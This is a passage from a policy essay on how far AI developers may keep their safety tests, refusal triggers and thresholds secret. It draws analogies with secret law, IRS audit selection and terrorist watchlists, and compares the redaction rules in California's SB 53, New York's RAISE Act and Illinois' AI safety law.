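Government guidance is similar but vaguer. In its draft, NIST asks developers to publish as much about their tests as they can without endangering the public, and as much about their safeguards as they can "without rendering the safeguards ineffective". Abbate and Lekas, writing for a software trade association about an earlier draft in 2024, warned that detailed disclosure of safeguards could give malicious actors "a roadmap for exploitation". NIST's wording accounts for this danger but leaves the developer to decide when a detail would make a safeguard ineffective.

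McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) go further towards openness in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that they developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under it, a report should state which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were active, and what result would have ruled a dangerous ability in or out. If a detail is too hazardous to publish, the developer should give it to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report.

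The two sets of norms conflict most clearly over elicitation, the techniques that testers use to get the best performance out of a model. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to describe these techniques in enough detail for readers to interpret the results. The Forum puts the details in its second tier, though it acknowledges that many experts would make them public. Both positions are reasonable, because a low score means little if the testers didn't try hard, but a good description of how to get more out of a model could also help someone misuse it. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that evaluators publish their general approach and the number of hours they spent.

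It also reports that some experts think a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. This makes sense for security, since the details of a failed attempt usually help attackers less than the details of a successful one. But the public may then learn the least about the most dangerous models. Publishing the overall risk level, as the Forum recommends, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

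### Why commercial secrets need a different defence

The Forum's tiers sometimes restrict information for both security and business reasons. Detailed methods stay out of the public tier partly because some datasets contain hazardous knowledge and partly because others are proprietary. Training data stays private because of both misuse risks and "proprietary concerns". In Bostrom's terms, the first is an enemy hazard and the second is an intellectual property hazard.

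One way to tell whether secrecy protects the public is to ask what an attacker could do with the information that they could not do before. Suppose a company spends a year writing a test of ordinary laboratory skills. The test would be valuable to a rival but of little use to anyone planning an attack. The company may have a fair commercial reason to keep it private, and a scientific one if publication would spoil it, but it should not claim to be protecting the public from a weapon.

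The two kinds of secrecy can also last for different lengths of time. A developer no longer has a security reason to hide a trigger once it has replaced the filter, but the method used to build the filter may be valuable to competitors for years.

### What secrecy costs defenders and scientists

Information that helps attackers often helps defenders too. McCaslin and colleagues note that published results can give governments and others time to prepare safeguards and speed up work on defensive technologies before a dangerous ability becomes widespread. For example, a company that makes DNA to order could tighten its screening if it knew which kinds of task models had recently learned to do. If it found out a year later, attackers might have had those abilities for most of that year.

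Developers have partly solved this problem among themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* page, member firms agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This matters because one company's models may have the same weakness as another's. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes plans to share material that is "too sensitive to release publicly". Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for information to reach "the right sets of actors" in time, but these may not include hospitals, small developers or university laboratories.

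Government testers are better placed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits their feedback with improving the company's security measures. The benefit came from showing outside experts a system that the public could not examine, which suggests that a developer loses something whenever it keeps such experts out.

Independent scientists lose the ability to check and improve the tests. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a published test of laboratory protocols that OpenAI made harder by replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. This may well have been an improvement, but outsiders can't compare the new scores with the old ones unless OpenAI documents the change carefully. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), which compares recent reports with the STREAM standard, adds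 that developers sometimes test models under severe time pressure before release. That makes mistakes more likely, and a wider group of reviewers would be more likely to catch them.

Undisclosed mistakes can cause serious harm. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, exposing many patients to a serious risk of heart disease. Merck concealed the data deliberately, and nobody needs to assume that AI developers are doing the same. But patients would have been in just as much danger if the company had honestly misread its data and kept it from everyone who could have corrected the error.

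Secret triggers also create a problem for outside scientists who want to measure a filter, because they have to send it many borderline requests, as an attacker does. In the model above, an honest researcher who sends 1,000 probes has a 99.3% chance of being flagged. NIST's draft recommends that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or restrict their accounts if they follow the developer's published rules for reporting flaws. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend legal protection for outside evaluators. Without such protection, a developer that hides its trigger may also end up banning the people most likely to find out whether the filter works.

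## Public rules with secret enforcement details

A developer can publish a prohibition and keep secret the triggers that make its model refuse. Governments have similarly long published some laws while letting only officials read the instructions for applying them. Tax audits and terrorist watchlists in the United States show how much the fairness of such an arrangement depends on its details.

### Fuller on promulgation

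The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that a system of rules must meet eight requirements to count as law. One is promulgation, which requires lawmakers to make the rules known to the people who live under them. In *The Morality of Law*, Fuller imagines a king who writes a legal code and promises to decide every case by it, but keeps it secret, which his subjects deeply resent. Even if the king applies the code consistently, they can't plan their lives around it or tell when he departs from it.

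Publishing rules also helps people challenge officials who exceed their authority. *Secret Law* (Manes, 2018) gives the example of a police officer who stops a driver. Because traffic law is public, the driver can find out what the officer may demand and object if the officer goes too far. If the law were secret, the driver could only comply and hope the officer was following it.

Fuller allowed for exceptions where "we must bow to grim necessity". For example, a legislature might have to hide the details of a law that pays for research into a new weapon. But such a law does not tell citizens to do anything, so nobody could break it by accident, which makes it a weak precedent for hiding rules that people have to obey.

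### Rules for the public and rules for officials

A refusal trigger controls what the filter does, so it is not obviously a rule that users have to obey. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, distinguishes conduct rules, which tell the public how to behave, from decision rules, which tell officials how to respond. The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham, who pointed out that "Let no man steal" and an order to judges to hang convicted thieves are separate laws, because they address different people and command different acts. Bentham thought that the order to the judges implied the ban on stealing. Dan-Cohen replies that lawmakers can have good reasons to make the two kinds of rule differ.

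Dan-Cohen imagines a society with the public in one soundproof chamber and officials in another, so that lawmakers can send each group its own message. He calls this acoustic separation. Suppose someone commits a crime because another person threatened them. If the law openly excuses people who act under duress, some will give in to threats too easily. If the law never excuses them, courts will punish people for yielding to pressure that the judge might also have yielded to. With acoustic separation, lawmakers can tell the public that the crime is forbidden and quietly tell judges to excuse people who had no real choice.

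No real society completely hides its rules for officials from the public, but officials usually know these decision rules better than the public does. Dan-Cohen argues that criminal law sometimes takes advantage of this gap. Even if the decision rules were completely hidden, people might still guess them from the pattern of decisions, as an attacker does when probing a filter.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is a conduct rule, and the constitution behind its biology filter is a set of decision rules addressed to a machine. But the comparison with duress fails in an important way, because the hidden rule on duress is more lenient than the public one, while the filter blocks some harmless requests that the policy allows. Dan-Cohen observes that hardly anyone will complain about not receiving an expected punishment, but biologists who have followed the policy and are still refused have reason to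 complain.

Dan-Cohen concludes that sending people different messages is compatible with the rule of law, but that this leaves the practice's moral problems unsolved. He does not claim that the practice is legitimate, even when the hidden rule is lenient.

### How the IRS chooses whom to audit

American tax law is public, so anyone can look up what counts as income and which expenses they may deduct. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits only some tax returns, and it does not publish the formula it uses to help choose them.

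Under the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information* (2021), the IRS does not have to disclose its standards for selecting returns for audit, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" the assessment, collection or enforcement of taxes. The IRS's *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019), an email from one of the agency's lawyers, applies this provision to the DIF score, which estimates how likely an audit is to change what someone owes. The lawyer concluded that the agency could withhold a score covered by the provision without relying on any other legal privilege.

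Keeping the formula secret makes it harder to cheat. If people knew that it flagged charitable deductions above a certain share of income, some would invent donations that total just under that share. Honest taxpayers have no comparable use for the formula, because the tax code already explains how to fill in their returns.

The hidden formula affects who gets audited, but the auditor has to use the public tax code to determine what they owe. A taxpayer who disagrees with the result can challenge it in court.

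The IRS has also explained in general terms how it chooses returns to audit. *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS*, a 1980s paper by IRS employee Hiniker, lists reasons such as information from third parties, claims for refunds, and links to other returns under examination. The agency also picks a few returns at random.

Some outsiders can check how the system works. The chairs of Congress's tax committees can request information about individual returns, including whether the IRS audited them, though a committee must normally meet in closed session to receive anything that identifies a taxpayer. In *IRS Return Selection*, GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the IRS division for small businesses and self-employed people chooses returns to audit. GAO found that some procedures met the required standards, but that the division had unclear objectives and documented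 its decisions inconsistently. It recommended better records to reduce "the potential for error and unfairness".

This finding is both reassuring and worrying. Audits take people's time and money even if they owe nothing, and a badly designed formula could burden one group for years without its members being able to prove it. Courts may not help much either. In *Long v. U.S.*, a dispute over data from an IRS programme that measured taxpayers' compliance, a district court considered only whether the records were of the protected kind and whether the tax authorities had in fact determined that disclosure would do serious harm, not whether that determination was correct.

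### Terrorist watchlists

The US government also kept its criteria for terrorist watchlists secret, with much worse results. According to Manes, its main database listed more than a million people, and the government had reportedly watchlisted about 680,000 of them as known or suspected terrorists. About 5,000 of those were American citizens or permanent residents. People on the No-Fly List could not fly in US airspace. Others on the watchlists faced longer questioning or more serious consequences, because the government shared the lists with local police, foreign governments and some private organisations.

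For years, the only rule the U.S. government disclosed was that it needed "reasonable suspicion" to add someone to a watchlist. It did not disclose what it had to suspect the person of doing, or what the person had to show to get off the list. The public learned the criteria in July 2014, when someone leaked the government's guidance to journalists. After years of litigation, the government officially described its general criteria for the No-Fly List, but as of 2018 it still withheld the details and the rules for its other watchlists.

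An FBI agent once misunderstood a form and put a Stanford graduate student on the No-Fly List. The government fought her lawsuit, and the error came to light only at trial, eight years after she filed it. The judge called her treatment "Kafkaesque". In another lawsuit, Muslim Americans alleged that the FBI had threatened to keep them on the list unless they became informants. Secret criteria make such an allegation hard to test, because outsiders can't tell whether a person meets them.

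Audit selection is easier to defend than the No-Fly List because taxpayers know what the law requires of them and can contest an audit's result under that law. Travellers had no published rule to follow to stay off the No-Fly List. Being listed was itself the penalty, since no official then examined the traveller's conduct under a public standard. A court hearing a challenge to the list found that the constitutional right to fair procedures applied, but did not order the government to disclose its detailed criteria. The government later agreed to give some people some of the reasons for listing them. This lets a person correct a factual mistake, but is much less useful for arguing that the criteria are too broad.

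### Whether a refusal trigger is secret law

In 2009 the philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that secret law undermines a ruler's right to rule. In a passage that Manes quotes, Kutz reasons that a claim to rule is founded in law, which has "aspirations beyond mere thuggish control". A ruler who appeals to law claims that people have a reason to comply besides fear of the consequences, but people who cannot know the law have only that fear. This argument goes further than the complaint that people need fair warning, because it applies even to a secret law that treats everyone well.

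A government can also make secret law by reinterpreting a public law in secret. The Brennan Center's *The New Era of Secret Law* describes a Justice Department memorandum that The Washington Post revealed in 2004. The memorandum concluded that laws against torture did not bind officials interrogating suspected members of Al Qaeda or the Taliban. The laws were still public, but people could no longer tell from reading them what officials thought they were allowed to do.

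Manes defines secret law broadly, as general rules that officials treat as binding but the public cannot officially access. The IRS's audit standards fit this definition too, so calling a rule secret law does not by itself settle whether its secrecy is acceptable. Manes suggests looking at how much a rule affects the public, how far people could have foreseen it from published law, how much detail they can see, how long the secrecy will last, and how widely officials share the secret.

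| | Audit standards | No-Fly List before the 2014 leak | Trigger in a biology filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the person | An examination, which may be costly | Loss of air travel | A weaker answer or none |
| Foreseeable from public rules | Mostly: false returns attract attention | No | Partly: topics are public, the exact margin is not |
| Published detail | General reasons | A standard of proof only | Topics and examples |
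| Time limit on secrecy | None in the statute | None | None announced, but triggers change often |
| Who knows the details | IRS officials | Officials in several agencies | Mainly the developer's staff |

Foreseeability matters most for refusal triggers. Manes gives the example of a statute that lets the FBI demand "toll billing records" from phone companies. If a secret FBI rule applied it to mobile phones as well as landlines, nobody who had read the statute would be surprised. By contrast, section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act let the FBI obtain "tangible things" relevant to an investigation. Civil liberties groups feared that the FBI would use it to get library records, and for years they put most of their effort into lobbying against that. In 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed a bigger problem, which was that a secret court had been allowing the government to use section 215 to collect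 the phone records of practically everyone in the country.

A filter that blocks detailed questions about growing a dangerous virus is like the rule on mobile phones. Users can tell from the public prohibition that such help is forbidden, even if they can't predict which wording will set off the filter. Much like an audit formula, the trigger helps detect violations of a rule everyone can read. The safeguard that silently gave worse answers to people Anthropic suspected of building competing models was closer to section 215, because someone who had read the *Usage Policy* could hardly have guessed that the model would do this.

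Many cases fall between these two. At Fable 5's launch, a teacher who had read only the prohibition would not have expected "What is protein?" to go to a weaker model. Listing the restricted topics largely solves this problem. A developer needs to publish more about a wider safety margin, because users are less able to predict what will happen from the prohibition alone.

Manes also limits the argument that secrecy prevents evasion. Criminals could exploit a police department's rules on the use of force, yet nearly every American police force publishes them. Manes would accept the argument only if an activity is particularly easy to evade, knowing the rule would really help people evade it, and evasion would stop officials from doing their job rather than make it a little harder. The exact boundary of a biology filter could meet these conditions, but a list of restricted topics almost certainly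 does not.

An auditor checks a tax return against the tax code after the IRS formula flags it, but usually nobody checks a blocked request against the usage policy. The filter's decision is then final, even if the developer publishes its topics. An appeal would make the two systems more alike, as long as the reviewer asked whether the request broke the published rule, not just whether the filter had worked as designed.

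Rules that classify users, as some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's do, are harder to defend than rules that classify requests. A researcher could follow every published rule and still get a low trust rating, without knowing why or how to improve it. This works like a watchlist, although losing some help from a chatbot is far less serious than losing the ability to fly. Secrecy about account bans could also discourage legitimate work, as Manes fears watchlists do. For example, a virologist who does not know what gets people banned may stop asking about viruses.

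### Openness about the decision to keep a secret

A developer with a good reason to hide its triggers still has to persuade the public that the reason is good. Democratic governments have the same problem, because officials are supposed to have the public's consent but can't ask people to approve a secret operation without revealing it. *Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson, 1999) compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which measuring one property of a particle makes another less certain.

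Thompson's answer is that officials may keep a policy secret, but they must publicly defend the decision to do so. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) describes how this can work over time. The public first decides how much secrecy to allow, and for what purposes. Officials then act without revealing everything they do, and people judge the results later. The audit provision covers the first two stages, since Congress voted openly to let the IRS keep its standards secret, but it sets no date for a later judgement.

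This demands more than Kant's test, because officials have to defend their secrecy to real people and not just to an imagined audience. A developer could meet the demand by saying that it will not publish the exact point at which its biology filter starts to refuse, explaining how an attacker could use that information, naming the person responsible for the decision, and setting a date for reviewing it. Without knowing the exact point, biologists could still argue that the filter hinders their work too much, and security researchers could still argue that attackers will find that point anyway.

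A company is in a weaker position than a legislature to justify keeping enforcement details secret. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy*, an essay that revisits Thompson's argument, connects the problem to the idea that political authority is content-independent, meaning that people who accept an authority have a reason to comply with its decisions because of who made them, whatever they contain. That could explain why citizens might sometimes accept a decision they can't examine. But voters did not choose an AI developer's executives and cannot remove them, so the developer has to rely more on the quality of its reasons, which are harder to assess when part of the evidence is missing.

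### Secrets that nobody knows about

People can demand a justification for a secret only if they know the secret exists. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele called a secret shallow if the people it is kept from know that something is being withheld, and deep if they don't. In 1996 Thompson and the political theorist Amy Gutmann applied the distinction to governments. Citizens can challenge officials over a shallow secret, but a deep one leaves them "entirely at the mercy of the secret-keepers".

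Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree. A secret becomes shallower as more people know of it, as those people come from a wider range of institutions, as they know more about it, and as they find out sooner. Suppose the CIA is planning to assassinate a foreign leader and only its own senior officers and a few White House officials know. Telling some Justice Department lawyers would make the secret shallower even if the public learned nothing, because the lawyers have a different job and might well object that the plan is illegal.

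Pozen finds it hard to see how a democracy could justify deep secrets. When a secret is shallow, people know roughly what they are missing and can protest, so officials often have some basis for thinking that the public would accept it. Officials who keep a deep secret have never tested whether the public would accept it. If people authorised secrets that nobody could ever discover or check, they would be giving up self-government on those matters.

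Similarly, a developer that publishes a safety report with a marked gap keeps a shallow secret. If it deletes the same passage without marking the gap, readers won't know that anything is missing. Limits on a model's answers can differ in the same way. A notice that a biology filter blocked a request reveals that a trigger exists but not what it is. A user who got worse answers from Fable 5 without being told might have thought that the model was just bad at the task.

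Pozen points out that hardly any secret is deep if it is described generally enough. Everyone may know that the president is trying to defeat terrorists without anticipating every method the president might use. A developer could likewise announce that it "sometimes withholds information for safety reasons" and claim that all its secrets are shallow. The notice has to be specific enough for someone to question a particular omission, for example by identifying the model and the type of test. SB 53 reflects this idea by requiring developers to explain their redactions.

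Occasionally, a notice that specific would point attackers to the dangerous finding. American agencies face this problem when someone requests a document whose existence is sensitive, and they may refuse to confirm or deny that they have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that an agency can openly defend even these answers, known as Glomar responses, under a general rule. The public must be able to debate the legitimate grounds for them, and procedures must exist to check their use. Without such checks, a developer could use the same answer to hide anything.

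A secret can be unacceptable even when the public knows it exists. The legal scholar Condon warns that governments can use such secrets, which Pozen calls shallow, to conceal illegal conduct. The No-Fly List was a shallow secret, since the public knew that it existed and that the government was withholding the criteria. People complained about this, but for years their complaints achieved little.

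### Judging reasons without seeing the contents

Under Thompson's proposal, the public can decide whether "this would help someone make a weapon" is a good reason for secrecy, but can't check whether it is true of the withheld passage. A developer that wanted to hide an embarrassing test result could give the same reason.

The US government, for example, refused for years to publish its rules for handling Americans' communications picked up while spying on foreigners, saying the rules would reveal intelligence methods. Protecting such methods is a good reason for secrecy in general. But after Snowden leaked the rules and the government released a redacted version, Manes found that they mostly described protections for Americans and revealed little about how the government collected information. Few outsiders could have known this while the rules were secret.

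A time limit on secrecy helps because it forces officials to reconsider. It also suits refusal triggers, which lose much of their security value once the developer replaces the filter. But Manes observes that secrecy tends to continue by inertia, since officials can nearly always think of some risk in disclosure. President Obama said he wanted a broader debate about intelligence, yet the government began to release its legal opinions only after Snowden's leaks. A binding deadline is better than a promise, but it can also fail. Section 215 was due to expire in 2010 and again in 2011, and Congress renewed it before the public knew how the government was using it.

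Elected representatives, who are accountable to voters, could compare the secret contents with the justification, but the history of section 215 is discouraging. By 2011 the Justice Department appeared to have made its interpretation available to members of Congress, but they had to read it in a secure room, often without expert staff, and could not discuss it freely. Few members read it. Jim Sensenbrenner, one of the law's original sponsors, later wrote that he would have voted against renewing it if he had known how the government was using it.

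The few senators who objected could describe the danger only through vague hypothetical examples. In December 2012 the Senate voted 54 to 37 against an amendment to publish significant interpretations of surveillance law. Similar reforms passed with support from both parties after the leaks. Representatives with access can detect a false justification, but they may not be able to do much about it if they can't tell voters what they have seen.

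Later release lets everyone make the comparison. Officials have a reason to be honest because they know people will eventually read what they wrote, and the public learns whose justifications to believe next time. But by then the policy may have done harm, and the people responsible may have left. Legislatures also tend to accept the policies they discover. Manes notes that after newspapers exposed President George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping, Congress authorised much of it and protected the phone companies that had helped.

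Some information about AI misuse may never be safe to release. A developer can publish an old filter's triggers after a few years, but a workable method for making a pathogen could be just as dangerous in twenty years. The public will never be able to check for itself whether keeping secrets of that kind is justified.

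## What California's SB 53 lets developers redact

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. They may redact these safety documents, but they must publicly describe what they removed and explain why. The effect of this requirement depends on what they must publish.

### Who has to publish

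SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties relevant here apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could release an equally powerful model and have to publish only a short report on basics such as the model's release date, supported languages and general restrictions on use.

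The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's framework does.

The model must also do one of a few specified things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a person directs step by step seems to fall outside the definition. A developer could therefore omit what it knows about such attacks from its SB 53 documents without redacting anything.

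### What they have to publish

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include applying safeguards, using outside evaluators, protecting unreleased models from theft and, under section 22757.12(a)(2), "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. A developer could argue that this last item only requires it to describe how it sets its thresholds, not what they are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish their main thresholds anyway, but a more secretive company might make that argument.

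The duty to comply lets the state enforce promises that were voluntary, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The state would find it fairly easy to show that a developer had ignored a numerical threshold, and much harder to show that it had failed to use "holistic judgment", which is what OpenAI promises.

If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When Anthropic reworded its higher weapons threshold, outsiders had to guess why. A developer that made a similar change to its SB 53 framework would have to publish its reason.

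When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include these in a system card.

SB 53 requires some disclosure about three of the four layers of a misuse rule. Every frontier developer must publish a model's generally applicable restrictions, which include prohibited uses. Large developers must also write about capability thresholds in their frameworks and capability findings in their summaries. Developers don't have to publish refusal triggers, because they can describe their approach to safeguards without revealing when their filters refuse. Restrictions on particular users, such as OpenAI's tighter limits for accounts it considers higher risk, may not count as "generally applicable".

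A developer only needs to redact what it would otherwise have to publish. A summary leaves most things out, and SB 53 does not require a developer to list what it omitted. If a company's biology filter does badly in a test and the company summarizes the test in one bland sentence, it has not redacted anything, so it does not have to explain the omission.

The main protection against this is subdivision (e), which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The bland sentence might well be misleading. Leaving out a test entirely is harder to challenge, unless the developer was required to summarise it.

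### The redaction rule, phrase by phrase

Subdivision (f) allows redactions that are "necessary" to protect a developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States. A developer may also redact to comply with federal or state law. The list does not include avoiding embarrassment or regulation. To hide a finding so that regulators would not act, a developer would have to break the law or pretend to have another reason.

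A redaction is not necessary if it is merely convenient or removes more than it needs to. If one sentence in a paragraph is dangerous, the developer should remove only that sentence.

The requirement that a redaction be "necessary" is much harder to meet for public safety than for trade secrets. A developer that cites public safety is making a claim about what an attacker could do with the passage, which other people can dispute. But publishing a trade secret destroys it, so redaction is almost always necessary to protect one, however badly the public needs the information.

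Much then depends on what counts as a trade secret, which SB 53 does not define. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original version of New York's law, defined it in a fairly standard way, as information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A new method of testing models could easily qualify. A capability threshold probably would not, since it is hard to see what a rival would gain from knowing when another company tightens its safeguards. Findings are harder to classify, because a competitor might pay a lot to learn what an unreleased model can do.

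The cybersecurity ground for redaction covers only the developer's own security, such as how it guards a model against theft. Flaws in other companies' software, like those that Astra exploited, would fall under the public safety or national security grounds.

Under a separate provision near the end of the act, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. This exception may allow more secrecy than any of the grounds for redaction. If such a contract forbade a developer to mention a test, the developer could arguably leave the test out of its summary without explaining the omission.

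When a developer redacts something, it must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published document. "Character" presumably means the kind of information removed. The law refers to "the redaction" in the singular, which suggests that each one needs its own description, but a developer might try to cover many redactions with one general note.

A developer must describe its redactions, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". On a sensible reading, the description may be only as vague as it must be to protect the secret. Under that reading, the exception should rarely matter, since a developer can say that a passage lists laboratory tasks without revealing the tasks. But the developer decides how to apply the exception. If it concluded that even admitting to a gap would be dangerous, it could apparently leave the gap unmarked,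 and readers would not know there was anything to object to.

Finally, the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. This preserves the evidence that anyone would need to judge the redaction later.

### Who can check a redaction

Nobody has to approve a redaction before publication, and the section gives neither the public nor the state a right to inspect the redacted text. The Attorney General may be able to obtain it in an investigation or lawsuit, but would first need reason to suspect that the redaction was improper.

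Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, and only from large developers. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and is capped at $1 million, less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. The total could be higher if a court treated each improper redaction as a separate violation.

The penalties apply to a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a document with an unnecessary or unexplained redaction is presumably not compliant. They also apply to a developer that makes misleading statements, fails to report incidents or breaches its own framework. They do not clearly cover failing to keep the unredacted text, although that text is the best evidence in a dispute about a redaction.

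In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises SB 53 for having "no systematic way to verify compliance". It predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

Whistleblowers are probably the most useful of these checks on redactions, because journalists can't see the redacted text. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they tell the Attorney General that their company has violated the law and have reasonable cause to believe it. Such an employee might well know that a published explanation for a redaction was false.

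### An invented redaction

Suppose that a developer's framework contains this threshold for biological weapons:

> A model reaches Level 2 if people with a basic science degree can use it to complete at least [redacted] of these eight laboratory tasks: [redacted].

The first redaction covers the number six, and the second covers the names of the tasks, which the developer chose because beginners usually fail at them.

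There is a good safety reason to hide the names, since together they would show an attacker where to get help. There is no such reason to hide the number. It shows how much help the developer will tolerate before it strengthens its safeguards, and an attacker can do almost nothing with it. A developer that wanted to comply with SB 53 would restore the number and explain the remaining gap:

> We removed the names of eight laboratory tasks to protect public safety. Beginners usually fail at these tasks, so a list of them could help someone plan an attack.

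An evasive developer would leave both gaps and write something like this:

> We have omitted certain proprietary and security-sensitive details in accordance with applicable law.

People can challenge the compliant explanation without seeing the hidden text. A biologist could point out that a published test already lists the same tasks, so hiding them protects very little. Another might suggest publishing broad categories of task instead of removing everything. Because the number is visible, people can also argue that six is too high, and that a model should reach Level 2 if it gets beginners through four of the tasks.

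They could not tell if the explanation was false. For example, the developer might also have used the second gap to hide an exemption for any model that a rival has already matched. That exemption is not the name of a laboratory task, and publishing it would not help an attacker. Hiding it would violate the redaction rule, and probably the ban on misleading statements too, but outsiders would learn of the violation only if an employee reported it or the Attorney General obtained the text.

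The evasive explanation is easier to challenge, because readers cannot tell from it whether the redactions hide numbers, tasks or exemptions, or which reason applies to which redaction. The law's exception for sensitive details, which the developer would probably cite, does not cover this omission, because the developer could have written "we removed a number" without giving away a trade secret or helping an attacker. The developer would also have to explain how a rival could benefit from knowing the number.

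I expect the Attorney General would have a strong case here, but a biologist who noticed the problem could not bring it herself. She could complain to the Attorney General's office or a journalist. Even a successful case might not reveal the number, because SB 53 provides for a fine but not an order to publish it.

### Redaction in other bills

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which legislators passed before SB 53, had a stronger check on redactions. It would have required a developer to publish a redacted copy of its safety protocol and show the Attorney General the unredacted one on request. The bill allowed a redaction only if it was "reasonably necessary", which is if anything a looser test than SB 53's "necessary", but the Attorney General could have read the hidden text and applied the test. The protocol would also have had to be specific enough for a third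 party to tell readily whether the developer had followed it.

SB 53 requires developers to give the public a reason for their redactions, but it does not require them to show any official the unredacted text. SB 1047 would have given officials that text without requiring a public explanation. A legislature could easily require both the explanation and official access.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened the group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and SB 53 grew out of the group's recommendations. By July 2025 a draft already contained the redaction rule in essentially its final form, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators. Later amendments changed the material that the rule applied to.

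The July draft required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to publish assessments of the risks from models they used internally. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, they had to publish their reasons for releasing it anyway. The committee proposed amendments that would have required developers to state their capability thresholds, disclose when a model exceeded one, and undergo annual independent audits from 2030.

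In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They had dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They had also added the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith and limited disclosure of internal risk assessments to confidential summaries for the state. These changes reduced developers' need to redact without changing their power to do so.

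New York's law developed in a similar way. The original act, known as the RAISE Act, let state officials see a developer's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. It banned misleading statements and omissions, and it required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the Attorney General could also seek a court order against the developer.

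Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its redaction rule takes effect in January 2027 and matches California's almost word for word (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026). The act no longer includes the right of access, but it requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject, which leaves less room for vagueness than California's word "approaches".

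The amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also let a new state office consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The bill did not specify whether those frameworks would be unredacted, so the office might be able to restore some of the access the amendment removed.

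Illinois adopted the same redaction rule but also requires annual independent audits of these developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act, signed on July 6, 2026, as the first in any state to require such audits. In the Senate's engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028, and the auditor must have access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes.

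An Illinois auditor has to check compliance with the whole section that contains the redaction rule. That should include whether each redaction was necessary and whether the developer explained it properly, so the auditor could catch the hidden exemption in the invented example. But the developer may redact the auditor's report before publishing it, and state officials who ask for the report also receive a redacted copy. If the auditor concluded that a redaction was unjustified, the developer could try to redact the passage that explained why.

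| Law or bill | Test for a redaction | Public explanation | Who may see the missing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Reasonably necessary" | Not required for the protocol | Attorney General, on request |
| SB 53 | "Necessary" | Required, with an exception | Nobody specified |
| RAISE Act, original | "Necessary" | Not required | State officials, on request, except where federal law forbids it |
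| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Nobody specified |
| Illinois act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Independent auditor |

John Bailey compares the three enacted laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good reason not to write capability thresholds into law, but a much weaker reason to leave redactions unchecked, because a rule that lets an official read the redacted text does not become obsolete when models improve.

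### SB 53's first year

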